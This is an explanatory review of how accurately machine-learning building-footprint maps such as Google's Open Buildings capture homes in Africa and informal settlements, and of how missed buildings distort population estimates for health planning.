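ImageNet's gain of 0.070 over random weights is far too large to be chance. Its lead over the satellite-only versions is much less certain, because it is only about 0.02, roughly the size of the margin of error. The paper describes the satellite tasks alone as performing poorly, but they produced around 70% of ImageNet's gain.

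The satellite tasks may also have been too crude. A model can often guess a location from the colour of the soil, whereas ImageNet's labels name objects and have been checked by people. A million satellite images with detailed labels might have been a better starting point than ImageNet.

A complete ImageNet classifier would be useless for mapping buildings in satellite images because it labels whole pictures and has no class for buildings seen from above. Google reused only the encoder, which extracts features, and trained a new decoder from random weights. Features that respond to edges, corners and textures can still be useful, since these occur in roofs as well as in dogs and cars.

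This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is informal. Sirko and colleagues found that many first-layer weights in the satellite-only models were close to zero, and suspected that satellite images look too alike to teach a wide range of features. They did not test which ImageNet features helped, or whether the gain was as large in Timbuktu as elsewhere.

### Inhabited buildings in Ibadan and Lagos

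*Population Mapping in Informal Settlements with High-Resolution Satellite Imagery and Equitable Ground-Truth* (Klemmer, Yeboah and colleagues, 2020) describes an effort to identify which buildings people live in. Informal settlements also contain shops and places of worship, which a population estimate should leave out. Residents and remote volunteers traced buildings from satellite images, and trained residents then checked the map on the ground.

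The researchers divided their images into tiles 36 metres wide. They called a tile residential if homes covered at least 30% of it, which was true of about a third of the tiles. They trained on 1,056 tiles from two settlements in Ibadan and tested on 646 from a settlement in Lagos.

The best model was MobileNetV2, a small network, trained from random weights. It scored 75% on the training tiles and 63% on the Lagos tiles. Klemmer and colleagues report that starting from ImageNet weights lowered accuracy, but they give no score for that version.

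If about two-thirds of the Lagos tiles are non-residential, a program that always answered "non-residential" would score about 67%. The better version of the model scored 63%, with a margin of error of about 4 points, so by this measure it was no more accurate than that program. The study is therefore weak evidence about ImageNet weights, whatever caused the difference between the two versions.

Sample size alone is an unlikely cause. Google had about 95 times as many training images, each covering a much larger area, but pretraining usually helps most when labelled images are scarce. A small sample does make the result less reliable, because two equally good models could easily score up to 5 points apart on 646 tiles. The paper also reports no repeated runs.

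Accuracy was probably low because the task is hard. A home and a shop can have identical roofs, and no starting weights can make up for an image that does not show who uses the building. The 30% cut-off makes the task harder, because a tile with 29% homes gets the same label as empty ground. But these problems affect both versions, so they do not explain why ImageNet weights made the results worse.

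The training set-up might explain the low accuracy. A network with millions of weights can usually memorise 1,056 pictures, so 75% accuracy on the training tiles suggests that training stopped early or used poor settings. The paper does not report how quickly training changed the ImageNet weights, or whether some of them were kept fixed. Large early changes to these weights can destroy useful features before the new final layer has learned anything.

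Running both versions several times on two tasks would help to separate these explanations. The first task would be to tell built-up tiles from open ground, and the second to tell inhabited buildings from others. If ImageNet weights helped only with the first task, the difficulty would be in recognising homes. If they lowered accuracy on both, the training set-up would be the more likely cause.

### Leaving a country out of training

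Even Google's large training set covers Africa unevenly, with concentrations in East and West Africa. In *Building Coverage Estimation with Low-resolution Remote Sensing Imagery*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2023) tested a model on countries from which it had seen no examples. The model uses free images from the European Sentinel satellites to estimate how much of an area buildings cover. Each pixel is 10 metres wide, so the model does not try to outline individual houses.

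The model takes patches of 2,500 pixels and predicts how many contain buildings. The researchers trained each version on 15,000 patches, with labels from Open Buildings.

| Training patches | Test patches | Average error, in pixels per patch | R² (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | Africa | 75 | 0.89 |
| Rwanda | Rwanda | 28 | 0.94 |
| Africa without Rwanda | Rwanda | 42 | 0.84 |
| Africa without Uganda | Uganda | 208 | 0.57 |
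| Africa without Kenya | Kenya | 111 | 0.92 |

In Rwanda, the model trained elsewhere made errors about 50% larger than the local model's. Rwanda is the only country with both results, so the table does not show how much of the large Ugandan error came from leaving Uganda out of the training data. The local model was trained entirely on Rwandan patches. A continental model whose training data included only a few hundred of them might do nearly as well as the local model, or much worse.

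The R² values in the paper's text, 0.971 for the local setting and 0.962 for a left-out country, do not match those in its table. If the text is right, R² is only 0.009 lower for the left-out country.

The researchers also used hand-labelled images from six countries to test a model trained across Africa. Its R² was 0.97 in Brazil, higher than the 0.87 in Uganda, although its training data included no images from South America. Each result comes from a single area four kilometres wide, but the model can evidently perform well in some places missing from its training data.

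These hand-made labels are important because the main test uses Google's Open Buildings data as the reference. If that data lacks a settlement, a model that also misses it is scored as correct.

### Independent checks of the maps

Google's Open Buildings has grown to 1.8 billion outlines across Africa, South and South-East Asia, Latin America and the Caribbean, according to *Global gridded multi-temporal datasets to support human population distribution modelling*. Several rival maps now cover the same places and often disagree. In *Uncovering large inconsistencies between machine learning derived gridded settlement datasets*, Sekara, Martini and colleagues (2024) compared Google's map with two others in 42 African countries. They found large differences everywhere in how much land counted as settled, though such a comparison cannot show which map is right.

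*Global Building Area Estimation Products* (Lahrichi, Allabadi and colleagues, 2026) used a better reference, a worldwide collection of 1.49 million buildings that analysts had labelled by hand. The paper did not test Open Buildings itself. The closest substitute is the Global Building Atlas, which typically takes its outlines in the Global South from OpenStreetMap, which volunteers edit, or from Google. TEMPO is a Microsoft map of building density, and Overture combines outlines from several sources.

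| Continent | Global Building Atlas: R² / error in total area | TEMPO | Overture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 0.72 / +2% | 0.76 / +14% | 0.62 / +0.4% |
| Asia | 0.70 / −21% | 0.77 / −11% | 0.57 / −37% |
| North America | 0.89 / −4% | 0.90 / −3% | 0.88 / −5% |
| South America | 0.92 / +2% | 0.89 / −8% | 0.85 / −13% |

All three maps had a lower R² in Africa and Asia than in the Americas. In Africa, Overture's total area was almost exactly right, but its R² was the lowest of the three. It evidently had too much building area in some places and too little in others, and the errors cancelled out. A national total can therefore be accurate even when the figures for individual neighbourhoods are badly wrong.

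The reference images date from 2010 to 2020, so some apparent errors may be buildings that were built after the images were taken. In *A Comparative Assessment of Global Building and Settlement Datasets*, Balogun, Gevaert and colleagues (2026) found that matching the date of one settlement map to that of the reference images raised the map's F1 score by an average of 0.06.

Balogun and colleagues also tested Open Buildings Temporal, a Google product that maps buildings year by year from Sentinel images. It is less detailed than the Open Buildings outlines, so its scores do not apply directly to them. In 70 study areas, divided into cells 10 metres wide, it typically found 88% of the cells with buildings, but only 57% of the cells it marked as having buildings did.

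In their 2026 studies, Lahrichi and colleagues found that most maps were less accurate in dense urban areas, while Balogun and colleagues found that the accuracy of grid-based maps rose with building density. The main reason for the difference is probably the scoring. Balogun and colleagues scored maps on whether they correctly identified which cells contained buildings, which is easy where nearly every cell does. A map that marked every cell as built-up would have an F1 score of 0.18 where a tenth of cells contain buildings, but 0.95 where nine-tenths do. In a crowded city, estimating how much of each cell the buildings cover is a harder test.

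Small buildings are another weak point. Among mapped outlines of 20 to 40 square metres, between 71% and 81% had no match in the reference data, depending on the map. Some may be fragments of larger buildings, and others may be real sheds or homes missing from the reference data. Balogun and colleagues excluded anything under 20 square metres, so their results don't cover a shack measuring three metres by four.

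### Informal settlements

The most direct check in informal settlements is a student's 2023 internship report, Provin's *Performance Assessment of Remote Sensing Algorithms to Extract Building Footprints*. It compares maps by Google, Microsoft and the company Ecopia with building outlines in two settlements in Abidjan and two in Nairobi. The outlines came from detailed satellite images, and researchers had checked them on the ground.

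The maps generally showed fewer and larger buildings than the reference, because they merged neighbouring homes. Google's map came closest to the true number of buildings, while Ecopia's placed individual buildings more accurately. Microsoft's map showed only 7 buildings in the Mukuru study area in Nairobi, where the reference had 1,473. *Narrowing the gap for city building height predictions* also found Mukuru missing from Microsoft's map, present in Google's and only partly mapped in OpenStreetMap.

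Google's map also has gaps. *GlobalBuildingMap* shows a dense, informal part of Cairo where Google's outlines miss many buildings that the paper's own map includes. The example was selected for a paper presenting a rival map, so it does not show how common such gaps are.

*Evaluating the Quality of Open Building Datasets for Mapping Urban Inequality* (Okyere, Lu and Brunn, 2025) used OpenStreetMap as the reference for assessing building outlines in five cities. Google's outlines overlapped 61% of OpenStreetMap's buildings in Accra and 57% in Caracas. But OpenStreetMap had about 292,000 buildings in the Accra area and Google had 2.6 million, so the reference was very incomplete. The results also did not divide neatly between rich and poor cities. Microsoft's outlines overlapped 89% of OpenStreetMap's buildings in Houston, but only 45% in Berlin and 46% in Accra.

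*Benchmarking Open-Access Building Footprints* (2026) compared 11 maps with more than 200,000 hand-drawn building outlines in ten cities. On average, the maps underestimated the number of buildings by 34.0% but their total area by only 14.9%. Merging several buildings into one outline or missing many small buildings would produce this pattern. The study deliberately avoided fast-growing urban fringes, and Durban was its only African city.

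Researchers could now run a much larger check in informal settlements. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) offers more than 321,000 hand-mapped building outlines from 44 poor or informal areas in Africa, the Americas, Asia and Europe. These outlines come from satellite images, so checking a sample on the ground would still be useful.

### What missed buildings do to population estimates

The effect of a missed building on a population estimate depends on the method used. The simplest method multiplies the number of mapped buildings by an average number of residents per building. If an informal settlement has 8,000 homes with five people in each, but the map shows only 4,000 homes, the estimate is 20,000 people instead of 40,000.

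Another method starts from a census total and spreads it over the mapped buildings. Suppose the rest of the district has 12,000 homes, also with five people in each, and the map shows all of them. The district's 100,000 people are now spread over 16,000 mapped buildings:

| Area | True population | Estimate from the census total | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal settlement | 40,000 | 25,000 | −37.5% |
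| Rest of the district | 60,000 | 75,000 | +25% |

The total is correct, so nothing looks wrong at district level. But if a health service distributed vaccines according to this map, it would send too few to the settlement and too many elsewhere.

Merged outlines distort a population estimate less if it uses building area instead of the number of buildings. With the average errors from the ten-city comparison, assuming a fixed number of people per building would make the estimate about 34% too low, compared with about 15% for a fixed number per square metre. But outline area doesn't account for height, and a two-storey house has twice the floor space of a one-storey house with the same outline. Both methods also count shops as homes unless someone has recorded what the buildings are used for, as residents did in Ibadan and Lagos.

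Local surveys can correct some of these errors. If a survey in the imaginary settlement counted ten people per mapped building, the estimate would return to 40,000. This correction works only where the map misses a similar share of homes throughout the area, and it adds no people where the map shows no buildings.

Users can also create gaps by filtering out low-confidence outlines. Google gives every outline a confidence score and suggests cut-offs for different areas, for example to make 90% of the remaining outlines correct. Sirko and colleagues warn that the number of real buildings lost this way is unknown. A strict cut-off could remove many homes in places like Timbuktu, where the model has trouble telling roofs from sand.

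For some programmes, the location of each building matters as much as the total number. *Assessing the impact of building footprint dataset choice for health programme planning* compares maps by Google, Microsoft, Ecopia and OpenStreetMap for planning indoor insecticide spraying in Zambia. Planners could use a correct total to work out how much insecticide to buy, but spraying teams could still pass by homes missing from their map.
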